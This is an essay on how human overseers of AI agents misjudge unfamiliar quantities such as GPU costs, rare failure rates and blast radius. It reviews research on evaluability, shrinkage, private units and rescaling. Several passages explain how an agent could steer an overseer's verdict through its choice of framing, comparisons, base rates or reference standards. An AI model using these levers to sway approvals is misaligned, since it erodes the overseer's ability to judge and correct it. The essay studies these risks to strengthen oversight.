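# Eliciting reliable judgments from overseers who lack a sense of scale

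## What it means to lack a sense of scale

An overseer is a person who must approve, reject or rate what an AI system does or proposes. Much of this work involves judging quantities, such as the cost of a computation, the chance of a rare failure, or the number of programs that a change in shared code will affect. Few people have any experience of these quantities, and someone who has none can be wrong by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The answer also depends on elicitation, the procedure used to get a judgment from a person. Elicitation includes the question, the response scale, the accompanying information, and the order in which these are presented. Changing only the answer format has shifted the public's estimates of one risk about a million-fold. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied elicitation for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI.

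An invented example shows the difficulty. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, sends an engineer this message:

> I am requesting approval to test an update on 64 GPUs for 12 hours. The updated tool has an estimated failure chance of 1 in 20,000 per run and runs 400 times a day. The update changes 40 lines in a library that 1,200 services use.

GPUs are the processors on which AI models train and run. A library is code that other programs use, and a service is a program that keeps running and answers requests. Suppose the engineer has ten years of solid experience with payment software. She has probably never paid for a GPU. Sixty-four GPUs is a lot for a small university group and very little for a company that trains large models, and she can't tell from the message whether using them for twelve hours is a routine expense or would take a month's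 budget.

A failure with a 1 in 20,000 chance sounds like it will never happen, but that chance applies to each run, the tool runs all day, and the overseer is responsible for what happens over months. Her memory doesn't help her judge the rate either, because someone who has used a tool a few hundred times has usually seen no failure, whether the true rate is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2 million.

The reviewer can judge a forty-line change because she reviews changes of that size every day, but that familiarity may mislead her. The damage from a bad edit depends on how many of the 1,200 services call the altered code, and she has no feel for that.

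### Two rewrites from 2026

Real projects now produce numbers of this kind. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time, and they ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.) The change he had to accept or refuse added 1,009,272 lines.

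Nobody reads a million lines of code before approving it, so Sumner was mostly approving the process behind it. He relied on a test suite with more than a million checks, and on further copies of Claude whose only task was to find faults in the new code. He then checked that those reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the code himself next to the original.

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Stephen Toub (2026) reported that the result was 800,000 lines of production code and wrote that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Engineer's Codex (2026), summarising Toub's accounts in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, wrote that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the work took roughly three weeks of Toub's own time, spread over three and a half months. Toub led most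 of the work with a team supporting him, and he estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that engineers submitted the changes for review in 128 bundles, called pull requests. These averaged more than 6,000 lines each. People did review them, but a section of Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) is headed "No Human Read All 800,000 Lines of Rust".

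Neither account contains a request worded like the invented one, but both show engineers taking responsibility for work at a scale no engineer had handled alone before, and the numbers keep growing. Willison (2026) noted an Amazon project, also built by a swarm of agents, that had 29,684 commits (saved changes) in its first three weeks, or about one a minute, day and night.

### Where the judgment fails

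An overseer may not know the quantity. If the engineer is asked what the 64 GPUs will cost, she guesses. Someone can fix this failure by looking up the figure and telling her.

An overseer may also have a number but not know whether it is large or small, good or bad. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) called the knowledge she lacks evaluability information. It includes what is normal, what the best and worst values are, and how values are distributed between them. Their example is a traveller in a foreign country who knows exactly what a dollar is worth but can't tell whether $50 a night is a good price for a hotel room there.

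Bun's port contained an example of this. The program keeps a list of long file names, which overflows into extra blocks of memory. Each block held 2,048 entries in the original code, but the port left a placeholder of 64. This cut the list's maximum size from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. A reviewer who saw only the figure 270,272 could easily have thought it was generous.

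Readers who have no standard for judging a number can also miss an error in it. Sumner reported about 16,000 compiler errors (places where the code would not build) at one stage, which he called "massive" for one human but "not a crazy number for 64 claudes". Gergely's newsletter article for software engineers, *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, gives the figure as about 1,600 in a heading and 16,000 in the passage quoted beneath it. The difference is surely a typo, but either figure seems plausible to a reader who doesn't know how many errors to expect.

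The remaining failure is in weighing one consideration against another. The engineer may know what the test costs and what an outage would do, and still not know how much risk of an outage the test is worth. People in this position tend to rely on whatever they find easy to judge. In an experiment that Hsee and colleagues review, participants priced two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover and the other with 10,000 entries and no defects. Participants who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, while those who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries.

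*The evaluability bias in charitable giving* describes a general tendency for people to weight an attribute in proportion to how easily they can evaluate it, and to neglect criteria they would find more relevant on reflection. The dictionary buyers had two problems, since they didn't know what 10,000 entries amounted to and therefore gave the entries too little weight. An overseer who sees 40 familiar lines and 1,200 unfamiliar services could likewise give the services too little weight because they don't know what that number amounts to. Any of these failures can lead someone to click "approve", so a coding agent's high approval rate doesn't show how many approvers understood the request.

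### Fact and value

The cost of the GPUs is a question of fact, and so is the share of runs that will fail, even if nobody knows it yet. An overseer can be wrong about either, and an AI system that corrects her on the cost is helping her. Whether the test is worth the money and the risk is a question of value that the overseer is there to settle, so an AI system that corrects her on what the risk is worth has taken over her job.

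"Is that a lot?" usually mixes a question of fact with a question of values. Gergely called the $165,000 bill for porting Bun "whopping" and compared it with a software engineer's annual base salary. He then quoted another engineer, Mitchell Hashimoto, who called the same sum "an incredible deal" because nobody on that salary could have done the work in 11 days. Accounting can narrow this disagreement by estimating what the port would have cost otherwise. Sumner's estimate was three engineers for about a year, which makes the bill look small. But he also wrote that the realistic alternative was to skip the port and keep fixing bugs one by one. Compared with that, the $165,000 is all extra spending, and whether a more stable Bun justifies it depends on what one cares about, which accounting can't settle.

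### Measuring reliability

Answers to questions of fact can be scored. For quantities that people misjudge by factors of ten, the natural measure is the log error, the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. An estimate ten times too high has a log error of +1, and one a hundred times too low has a log error of −2.

Measuring error by subtraction penalizes an overestimate far more than an underestimate that is wrong by the same factor. If the true value is $1,000, an estimate of $100,000 misses by $99,000 and an estimate of $10 misses by only $990, although each is off by a factor of 100. Log error treats both errors equally, but it can't give a finite score to an estimate of zero. An overseer who says that a failure "can't happen" has an infinite log error if the true chance is above zero.

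Bias is the average log error of a group's or a method's answers. Noise is the scatter of the answers around their own average when different people judge the same case, or when one person judges it on different occasions. Psychologists often use the word "reliability" for low noise alone. That won't do for oversight, because a person can give the same answer every time and be wrong by a factor of a thousand every time. A better measure of reliability is the mean squared log error, which counts both, and it splits exactly:

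mean squared log error = bias² + noise variance

This follows from writing each log error as the bias *b* plus a personal deviation *d*. Its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The deviations average zero by construction, so averaging over people removes the middle term and leaves *b*² plus the noise variance, which is the average of *d*².

Suppose four people estimate the cost of a job that actually costs $1,000, and they would have given different estimates if asked in another way.

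| | Question A | Log error | Question B | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1,000 | 0 | $10 | −2 |
| Ben | $10,000 | +1 | $1,000 | 0 |
| Chloe | $10,000 | +1 | $10,000 | +1 |
| Dev | $100,000 | +2 | $10,000 | +1 |
| **Bias** | | +1 | | 0 |
| **Noise variance** | | 0.5 | | 1.5 |
| **Mean squared log error** | | 1.5 | | 1.5 |

If a single overseer decides each request, the two questions are equally good, because the typical error under both is a factor of about 17 (ten to the power of the square root of 1.5). If the organisation can ask several people and average the logarithms of their answers, question B is much better. Its four answers average exactly $1,000, while those to question A average $10,000. Asking more people who answer question A in the same way would make the average more stable, but it would still be ten times too high. To correct it, someone has to discover the bias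 on cases with known answers and then divide by ten.

The score does not account for the consequences of an error. A tenfold error in estimating the chance of failure counts as one unit whether it is an overestimate, which may waste an afternoon, or an underestimate, which may take down a payment system.

### Elasticity

Questions of value have no true answer to divide a judgment by, so log error, bias in this sense and their decomposition cannot be calculated. But we can still check whether a person's judgments respond to the quantity she says she cares about by measuring their elasticity, which is the percentage change in a judgment for a one per cent change in the quantity judged. An elasticity of 1 means the judgment changes in proportion to the quantity, and 0 means it does not change with the quantity at all. When two quantities are far apart, we can estimate elasticity by dividing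 the logarithm of the ratio between the two judgments by the logarithm of the ratio between the quantities.

Suppose an overseer would spend $1,000 to prevent an outage in 12 services and $1,100 to prevent the same outage in 1,200. The number of services grows a hundredfold, but the amount she would spend grows by only a tenth, an elasticity of about 0.02. Neither amount can be proved wrong on its own, but the two are very hard to defend together if she also holds that each affected service matters. Her elasticity needn't be 1, since she might reasonably think that the first few outages do most of the harm to customers' trust. An elasticity of 1 also wouldn't show that the amounts themselves are right, because someone who undervalues every outage a thousandfold can still respond in proportion to the number of services.

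Hsee and colleagues showed that people's ratings can respond much more to a score when they know its scale. They asked 294 college students to rate an invented university applicant from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score between 1,100 and 1,400. Among students who knew only that higher was better, the average rating rose from 5.13 for the lowest score to 5.84 for the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who also knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the average rose from 3.04 to 8.30, more than seven times as much.

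Percentage changes mean little on a 0-to-10 scale, so these are not elasticities in the strict sense. The exam was also fictional, and few engineers know as little about their subject as the students knew about that exam. The setting does resemble an approval queue in that each student judged one case alone. *When is more better* lists separate evaluation as a cause of insensitivity to magnitude, along with reliance on feeling over calculation and lack of evaluability.

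### Context and steering

The score range in that experiment is an example of context, which is information about scale that an overseer receives before judging. Context may be a conversion into familiar units, a comparison, a reference fact (the true value for a comparable item) or a base rate (how often events of the kind happen). Steering means changing an overseer's verdict through the selection, framing or order of information rather than through what the information shows. For example, "99.995% of runs succeed" gives the engineer the same information as "1 run in 20,000 fails", so if her verdict changes because an agent reports the first instead of the second, the agent has steered her.

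Harder cases arise because whoever supplies a comparison has to choose which one to use. The Bun bill can truthfully be compared to one engineer's salary for a year or to a year's work by three engineers, and the two comparisons push the verdict in opposite directions. A fair check is whether the verdict would stay the same under a different comparison that is equally true and relevant.

Framing still biases people who have good context. In two experiments, *The Intricate Nature of Evaluability* (2026) varied whether scenarios were worded positively or negatively and whether participants saw a base rate as a reference point. With the reference point, participants' evaluations tracked the size of the numbers more closely, but the wording biased them just as systematically as it did without one. The second experiment also varied the reference point, and evaluations depended heavily on how a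 number compared with it. An agent that chooses the base rate for its own approval request therefore partly controls how large the risk looks, even if the base rate is correct.

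## Theory: why unfamiliar quantities are misjudged by orders of magnitude

If an engineer guesses that a $100,000 job will cost $10,000, the guess alone doesn't show what went wrong. She may know which jobs cost more than others but not what any of them cost. She may have vaguely sensed that the sum was enormous, then lowered it to something more believable. She may use "expensive" for smaller sums than a colleague does. Even if someone gives her the right figure, it may not affect her decision. Psychologists and economists have a theory for each of these failures, and the theories call for different remedies.

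### Knowing the order but not the size

Brown and Siegler (1993), in *Metrics and Mappings*, distinguished two kinds of knowledge that people use to estimate quantities. Metric knowledge concerns the distribution as a whole, including its typical value and spread. Mapping knowledge concerns where each item stands relative to the others.

People judge which of two quantities is larger using different knowledge from what they use to judge how large each one is. An engineer can work out that one job costs more than another from a rule of thumb (it uses more processors) or from knowledge of the field (training a model usually costs more than running it once). But she can't work out from either clue whether the more expensive job costs hundreds of dollars or hundreds of thousands. She needs to have seen some prices to do that, and she may not have seen any.

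Suppose four jobs cost $20, $900, $15,000 and $400,000, and an overseer guesses $5, $20, $60 and $300. She ranks them correctly, but her average log10 error is about −1.9, which means her guesses are typically almost 90 times too low. Her guess for the most expensive job is more than 1,000 times too low.

If this is the problem, a few reference facts should help with many other items, because they show how the whole class of quantities is spread out. *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation* describes an experiment in which participants estimated the populations of 99 countries, studied the true figures for 24 of them, and then estimated all 99 again. Their estimates for the other 75 countries improved by 48%. Participants may merely have moved their later guesses towards the figures they had studied, an anchoring effect that Brown and Siegler later tested for directly.

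The theory also suggests asking overseers for the judgments they can make. Someone who can rank jobs by cost but can't estimate the amounts could provide the ranking, and a table of past bills could supply the prices. This only works if the overseer can rank the items. Most people have heard of most countries and have some idea which are big, but an engineer who has never looked at which services call a library may know as little about the order as about the numbers.

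### Noisy impressions and shrinkage

Another theory starts from how people sense the size of a number. When people glance at a cloud of dots and estimate how many there are, their errors grow in proportion to the number of dots. Someone who is typically off by 5 with 25 dots would be off by about 50 with 250. We would expect to see this pattern if the brain stored the logarithm of the number plus a random error of constant size.

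*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) reviews evidence that something similar happens with written numerals. For example, when people estimate the prices of products, the spread of their answers grows in proportion to the price, even though they first learned those prices as exact figures. So an overseer may repeat "$100,000" perfectly and still rely on a rough impression of its size when she decides whether a job is worth the money.

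Someone with a rough impression does best, on average, to combine it with what she expected beforehand, which statisticians call her prior. If she expects jobs to cost around $1,000 and this one strikes her as costing $100,000, part of the gap is probably an error in her impression. Her best estimate lies between the two numbers, and closer to whichever is more precise. This is called shrinkage. When the prior and the noise both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, it has a simple formula:

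expected log estimate = *w* × log(true value) + (1 − *w*) × log(prior centre)

*w* = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior variance measures how widely she expects costs to range, and the noise variance measures how rough her impression is. (Khaw and colleagues average the possible amounts instead of their logarithms, which multiplies every answer by the same constant and leaves *w* alone.)

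Suppose her prior centres on $1,000, the true cost is $100,000, and the two variances are equal, so *w* is 0.5. The logarithms of the two amounts are 3 and 5, so her expected log estimate is 4, and she answers $10,000, which is ten times too low. If the true cost rises tenfold to $1 million, her expected log estimate rises only to 4.5, and she answers about $32,000, roughly three times her earlier answer. The weight *w* is therefore the elasticity of her estimates with respect to the true cost, which is 0.5 here and would be 1 for an accurate judge.

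Her estimates are more accurate when there is less noise. If the noise variance is a quarter of the prior variance, *w* is 0.8 and she answers about $40,000 for the $100,000 job. A tenfold rise in the cost then raises her answer about sixfold. Shrinkage also inflates small amounts, so with equal variances she would put a $10 job at $100.

Shrinkage improves her accuracy as long as her prior matches the jobs she sees. Suppose both variances are 1 on the log scale, so that a typical deviation is a factor of ten. Over many jobs that follow her prior, shrinkage halves her mean squared log error, from 1 to 0.5. It makes her less accurate only on jobs that cost more than about 54 times $1,000, or less than about a 54th of it. The $100,000 job is one of these, with a mean squared log error of 1.25 with shrinkage and 1 without. Shrinkage therefore helps with routine requests but does the most harm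 on exceptional ones, which an agent working at a new scale will produce often.

The obvious remedies are to improve her prior, for instance by showing her what recent jobs cost, or to reduce the noise in her impression. Dot experiments support both parts of the mechanism. Khaw and colleagues describe two studies in which the pattern of over- and underestimation changed with the range of dots shown (1 to 30 in one, 1 to 100 in the other), as predicted if people shrink their estimates towards what they have come to expect. Participants who had to do a second task at the same time gave estimates that rose less steeply with the true number, which fits the idea that distraction adds noise. A reviewer who approves requests in between other work is in a somewhat similar position, though estimating a number of dots is very different from judging a bill.

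Khaw and colleagues don't think all numerical decisions work like this. Anyone who can count knows that $22 is more than $20, and people who calculate can avoid the noise altogether. This suggests another remedy, which is to have the overseer calculate the answer, or calculate it for her, instead of asking for her impression.

### Not knowing what to do with the number

An overseer can also read a number correctly but be unsure what to decide based on it. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, placed the noise at this later step. In their model, a person's average decision is a weighted mix of the best decision and a default, the answer she would give without thinking. The default gets more weight when her thinking is noisier.

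Enke and Graeber tested this on more than 3,000 participants, who priced lotteries, updated beliefs and forecast economic variables. After each answer, participants said how sure they were that it was close to their own best answer. Less certain participants gave answers that varied less with the true probabilities. When Enke and Graeber made the problems harder, for example by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions, uncertainty rose and the answers varied even less. This is good evidence that difficulty makes people's answers less sensitive to the quantities they are judging. It doesn't settle whether the cause is noise itself or people's awareness that they might be wrong, and Enke and Graeber leave that open.

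For rare events, even a slight pull towards a default can make an estimate wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose an overseer estimates, as a percentage, how often the tool that fails once in 20,000 runs will fail, and her answer puts 99% of the weight on the truth and 1% on a default of 50%. Her answer is 0.99 × 0.005% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 0.5%. That is 1 in 200, a hundred times too high. This example applies the formula well outside the range that Enke and Graeber tested, since their lotteries had chances of at least 1%. They also found that people were less uncertain near 0% and 100%, which would weaken the pull. Still, the example shows why an answer format that draws people towards a midpoint is risky when the truth is close to zero.

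The same mechanism appears in questions of value. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) reports 31 experiments with 8,200 participants on decisions about saving, effort, giving to others and voting, among other topics. In 93% of the experiments, people who were less sure of their best decision responded significantly less to the quantity that should have mattered. As stated uncertainty rose from 0% to 50%, the elasticity of their responses to that quantity fell by a third on average. Paying participants ten times as much made no meaningful difference, so they weren't simply being careless.

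Eight of these experiments had a correct answer, and in those people responded less than they should have. Most of the experiments had no known correct answer, so a low elasticity in them might have reflected what people wanted. The eight suggest that if an overseer would pay barely more to protect 1,200 services than to protect 12, it may be partly because she can't work out what her own values imply. She may need help with the reasoning, and an AI system that gives this help has to avoid supplying the values too.

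Enke and colleagues also found that people respond most strongly near "simple points", where the decision is easy because part of the problem disappears. For example, deciding how hard to work is easy if the wage is zero. By analogy, an overseer might react sharply to the difference between no affected services and a few, but hardly at all to the difference between a few hundred and a thousand.

The shrinkage formula assumes bell curves, but Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, proved a more general result. Noisier information pulls estimates further towards the prior mean whenever the noise is symmetric and the prior is symmetric and log-concave, which roughly means that the prior has a single peak and tails that thin out at least exponentially. Without symmetry, a person who reasons perfectly can overreact to a noisy signal or revise her estimate in the opposite direction.

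The dollar costs of outages are skewed, since most are small and a few are ruinous. Taking logarithms often makes such a distribution more symmetric, but someone who expects "almost always nothing, occasionally a catastrophe" has a skewed prior on either scale. For her, the formula may get even the direction of the error wrong.

### A large number that seems too large

In *Huge If True*, Graeber, Roth and colleagues (2026) used company earnings to study people who see a number exactly and know which way it should move their judgment, but not by how much. Investors know that unexpectedly high profits make a firm worth more, but they are unsure of the multiplier that converts an earnings surprise into a change in value. They know roughly how much share prices usually move, so when a surprise is enormous they conclude that the multiplier must be small.

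An overseer could reason in the same way about the 1,200 services. Suppose she thinks a bad edit does either $10 or $1,000 of harm per service, with equal probability. For a change that affects 12 services, the expected harm is about $6,000. For one that affects 1,200, the higher figure would mean $1.2 million. If she believes nobody would send her a request that dangerous, she rules it out and settles on $10 per service, or $12,000 in total, so her estimate only doubles when the number of services grows a hundredfold.

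Her reasoning is sound if past requests are a good guide to this one. It fails if the agent has started making bigger changes than anyone has made before, because then the $1.2 million may be real. Telling her the harm per service would fix this, but repeating or emphasising the number 1,200 would not.

Unusually, the model predicts that people who are less sure of the multiplier respond less to large numbers but more to small ones. At the extreme, they react only to whether a number is good or bad news. Graeber and colleagues tested this on almost 900 American adults with trading accounts, who forecast how the shares of five real firms would respond to earnings figures. About half had to read extra background text and answer within 40 seconds. This reduced their overall sensitivity to the size of the news by about a quarter but increased their sensitivity to small surprises by about a quarter.

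Nearly a quarter of a million real earnings announcements showed the same pattern. Share prices of firms that were harder to value moved less after large surprises and more after small ones. The sizes of these effects won't carry over to overseers, because investors and traders know far more about earnings than most overseers know about GPUs, and market prices combine many people's judgments. But the pattern is still a useful warning that an overseer might object to small excesses and approve huge ones.

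### Private units

People can give widely different numbers even when there is no true amount to estimate. In *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), mock jurors largely agreed on how severely to punish a company but disagreed widely on the dollar amount. The paper attributes this to each juror having to decide how many dollars correspond to a given severity of punishment.

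A category scale has a top and a bottom with a verbal description at each end, like a rating from 0 to 6. A magnitude scale, like dollars, has a meaningful zero and no upper limit. When psychologists use magnitude scales in the laboratory, for instance to measure how loud a noise seems, they usually set a modulus, a standard case with an agreed number. Without a modulus, each person chooses their own standard.

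Suppose one observer gives a stimulus 200 and another gives the same stimulus 10. If the first observer then gives a new stimulus 500, we can expect the second to give it about 25. They disagree twentyfold about both, but they agree that the new stimulus is two and a half times as strong. In symbols, each person's answer is

answer = *k* × perceived strength

where *k* is a constant that belongs to the person. It cancels out when we divide one of a person's answers by another, which is why ratios survive and absolute numbers don't.

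One shared standard is enough to remove this difference. If both observers agree to call the original stimulus 100, the first observer's 500 becomes 500 × 100/200 = 250, and the second observer's 25 becomes 25 × 100/10 = 250. An organisation could do the same by agreeing on what it would pay to prevent one well-understood outage and asking reviewers to judge other outages against it.

The standard has to be suitable. Sunstein and colleagues remark that jurors would probably still be at a loss in most cases if they knew only that $200 was right for a reckless act that did minimal harm. For questions of value, somebody also has to choose the standard's number, and doubling it doubles every answer that follows. The reviewers will then agree with one another, but at a level determined by whoever set the standard, so an AI system that proposes the standard for its own requests has a great deal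 of power to steer their answers.

### Numbers that carry no weight

The theories so far concern the number a person produces or the size she senses. Evaluability theory, which Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang developed from the work on hotel prices and dictionaries, concerns how much a number influences the overall judgment. When someone judges an option alone, an attribute without reference information gets little weight, as with the dictionaries.

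We can picture this as a sum of impressions. The 1,200 services give the engineer the impression "some number of services", and so would 12 or 12,000. Because the impression is the same each time, the number can't affect which requests she approves, even if she sincerely says it matters.

The overseer lacks much the same information as Brown and Siegler's metric knowledge, but here she needs it to use a figure she already has. The remedy is to show her the normal range, or to show her the request alongside others.

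Sunstein and colleagues found some evidence for this in their mock-jury study. Every participant judged one case in isolation and then nine more. Participants rated cases closer to the middle of the scale when they judged them in isolation. When they could compare cases, they rated serious ones as more serious and mild ones as milder. This effect was much smaller than the problems that arose when participants had to give amounts in dollars.

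Side-by-side judgment may not cure flat responses in general. Enke and colleagues had participants compare their decisions directly across several values of a quantity and found only mixed evidence that this helped. Language models, which might screen requests before a person sees them, show something like the same weakness. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models' ratings of outcomes were compressed when they judged each outcome alone and closer to linear when they judged many together. Part of this effect may come from the rating scale, which ran from −50 to +50, because a scale with limits can itself compress large values.

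### Telling the explanations apart

Private units and shrinkage produce different patterns when several people estimate the same jobs. The table shows what two invented reviewers, Erin and Farid, would estimate if they used private units, and if they both shrank towards $1,000 with *w* at 0.5. The figures leave out random scatter for simplicity.

| True cost | Erin, private unit | Farid, private unit | Erin and Farid, shrinkage |
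|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $3,200 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

If each reviewer has a private unit, the two reviewers' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred on every job, but each reviewer's estimate still rises tenfold when the cost does. If both reviewers shrink their estimates towards familiar quantities, they agree perfectly and are both wrong. Averaging can remove the noise from private units if those units lie evenly on either side of the correct one, but it leaves the bias from shrinkage in place.

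A single estimate of $10,000 for the $100,000 job fits either explanation, as Erin's answers show. To tell them apart, an organisation has to ask each reviewer about several jobs with known costs, then plot log estimates against log costs. Private units shift a reviewer's whole line up or down, while shrinkage flattens it.

Real reviewers will probably show both. If Erin is used to $100 jobs and Farid to $10,000 jobs, they shrink towards different priors, and their lines will be flat and at different heights. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) fitted a model with a scale constant, an exponent and random noise to eleven sets of human judgments of how often 41 causes of death occur. The true frequencies spanned five orders of magnitude. At the noise levels it found, a method for reconstructing people's beliefs could still recover roughly where a belief lay,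 but little else. The paper treats this as a pessimistic case, because recalling facts about the world is harder than comparing one's own beliefs.

Shrinkage also affects which standard to give reviewers. If their only problem is that they use private units, any standard works equally well. But suppose Erin's judgments shrink, with *w* at 0.5, and her standard is a job known to cost $1,000. The $100,000 job is a hundred times larger, but she senses it as ten times larger and answers $10,000, so the standard hasn't helped. With a $50,000 standard, she senses the true ratio of 2 as about 1.4 and answers about $71,000. If nobody knows which problem the reviewers have, a standard close to the case they have to judge is safer.

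*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) found that a twentyfold increase in the size of a Covid relief measure changed people's ratings of its effectiveness less when the sums were large. Raising a payment to individuals from $1,200 to $24,000 raised the average rating by about 36 points out of 100, while raising a national package from $100 billion to $2 trillion raised it by only about 10. Responses to the large sums were more compressed than a logarithm would make them. The simple version of shrinkage doesn't explain this, because it keeps *w* the same at every size and so predicts that both increases would have the same effect.

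Boyce-Jacino and colleagues point out that the comparison is imperfect because a national package covers much more than payments to individuals. It also uses ratings of effectiveness, not estimates of size, and people may reasonably think that $24,000 paid directly to someone would transform their life while doubting that $2 trillion would reach anyone. If the effect is genuine, the most likely fix is to let the noise grow more than proportionally with the number, so that *w* falls as numbers get larger. The newer theories can produce the same shape in other ways, since people also respond less as they move away from a simple point or become suspicious of a huge figure.

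Which account is right affects how approval requests should be written. If the noise on the logarithmic scale were constant, dividing every figure by the same amount would leave the ratios unchanged and shouldn't help people tell large sums apart. If noise grows with the size of the number on the page, dividing to get smaller numbers should help, even when the new units are unfamiliar. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues' later experiments on government budgets suggest that it does.

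## Laboratory experiments on units, comparisons and breaking a quantity into parts

### Smaller numbers

Boyce-Jacino and colleagues tested whether dividing large numbers makes them easier to tell apart, using the prices of eight US government programmes. In one experiment, 401 online participants saw each price for three seconds and then ranked the programmes by cost from memory, with a $5 bonus for a perfect ranking. Some participants saw national totals and others saw the same prices per person, so that $3 billion became $10.

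Eight programmes form 28 pairs, and someone guessing would order about 14 of them correctly. Participants who saw totals ordered an average of 17.90 pairs correctly (64%), and those who saw per-person prices averaged 19.22 (69%). The difference is probably not due to chance, but it isn't large, and only 34 people earned the bonus.

Per-person prices are both small and familiar, since most people spend $10 fairly often. To separate these effects, another experiment priced the programmes in "capitol domes", a made-up unit of $20 million (roughly what the materials in the dome of the US Capitol cost). Participants who saw prices of 1 to 750 domes ranked 19.9 pairs correctly on average, compared with 18.3 for those who saw dollars. The gain was about as big as before, so smaller numbers seem to help even when the unit is unfamiliar.

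Part of the benefit may come from putting every price in the same unit rather than from using smaller numbers. The national prices mixed millions with billions, so someone who remembered only "600" and "3" might rank $600 million above $3 billion. Domes and per-person dollars avoid this because each gives every price in a single unit. The experiments had no condition with all the totals in millions, which would have helped separate the two explanations. An organisation that writes every approval request in the same unit would gain whichever explanation is right.

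In the last experiment, participants chose which of two programmes to fund, one costing millions and the other billions. They picked the cheaper one 62.9% of the time when they saw total prices and 69.4% when they saw prices per person. The programmes were equally good in only half of the pairs, so these percentages don't measure accuracy. Still, all three experiments are better evidence for rescaling than the Covid relief experiment, whose two conditions weren't equivalent.

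Saiewitz and Piercey (2020) found in *Too Big to Comprehend?* that participants' support for a spending proposal did not depend on whether it cost $718 million or $718 billion. When other participants saw the same amounts expressed as $5.74 or $5,744 per household, their support did depend on the cost.

Rescaling could help an overseer compare many requests, for instance to pick out the most expensive ones in a queue. It helps less when the overseer has one request and no idea what is normal, because someone who learns that a job costs 40 domes still doesn't know whether that is a lot.

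### Valuing what a programme achieves

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, studied people whose work involves judgments of this kind. The participants were 191 mostly senior employees of 22 US federal agencies, 13% of those invited. Each employee read about six invented programmes, often in their own field, and chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one, from a list ranging from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

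Each description included how many people the programme would reach, how long its effects would last, and whether the measured result was the one that mattered or only a step towards it, such as clicks on an advert for a health group when the aim is to get people to join. Toma and Bell varied these features at random, so that some versions of a programme produced 10, 100 or 1,000 times as many person-years of benefit as the weakest version. For example, suppose a programme reaches a million people and raises the share who click by 10 percentage points. If 1 in 100 of those extra clickers joins and the effects last a year, the programme achieves 1,000 person-years.

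The elasticity of the policymakers' valuations was 0.33. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that ran the survey, reports a 90% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.45 in its summary, *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*. Among 500 members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

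Toma and Bell tried two aids. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side. The other, called the Impact Calculator, put the annual cost per person who would benefit next to every cost on the list. The figure added no new information, since the policymakers could have worked it out from the description. The table shows the elasticity under each display, and how much more money people would give to a programme that does 1,000 times as much good if that elasticity held across the whole range.

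| Display | Policymakers' elasticity | Value of 1,000 times the impact | Public's elasticity | Value of 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | 10 times | 0.21 | 4 times |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 60 times | 0.46 | 25 times |
| Impact Calculator | 0.53 | 40 times | 0.38 | 14 times |
| Both aids | not tested | | 0.60 | 65 times |

These gains are much bigger than those in the ranking experiments, but even with both aids, people's judgments were far from proportional. The side-by-side display also helped less than its elasticity suggests. Policymakers noticed which of the two programmes did more good, but they distinguished less well between programmes that did a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth as much. An overseer who compares a request with one bigger request may similarly conclude only that it is smaller.

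Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value people put on the weakest programmes, and they hardly changed valuations of the strongest ones. People who had used an aid were no more sensitive when they went back to judging without it. A training session therefore probably wouldn't be enough, and an organisation would have to build the aid into every request.

With the side-by-side display, 41% of the policymakers said they were more certain of their answers and 14% said they were less certain. With the calculator, 46% were more certain and 13% less. Members of the public also said at the end of the survey that the aids had made them more certain, but the certainty they reported after each answer hadn't risen. Policymakers who were more certain were also more sensitive to impact, but this wasn't true of the public, so an overseer's confidence may be poor evidence that she has taken the scale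 of a request into account.

The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a commentary on the study, notes that evaluation staff had put forward many of the participants, who may have been unusually attentive to evidence. It adds that the survey captured first impressions, while real funding decisions usually get more thought. Some approvals by overseers also get more thought, but others take seconds.

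### Is greater sensitivity more accurate?

A valuation has no true answer, so a higher elasticity is an improvement only if value should rise with impact. Toma and Bell assumed that value should be proportional to impact and used this as their benchmark.

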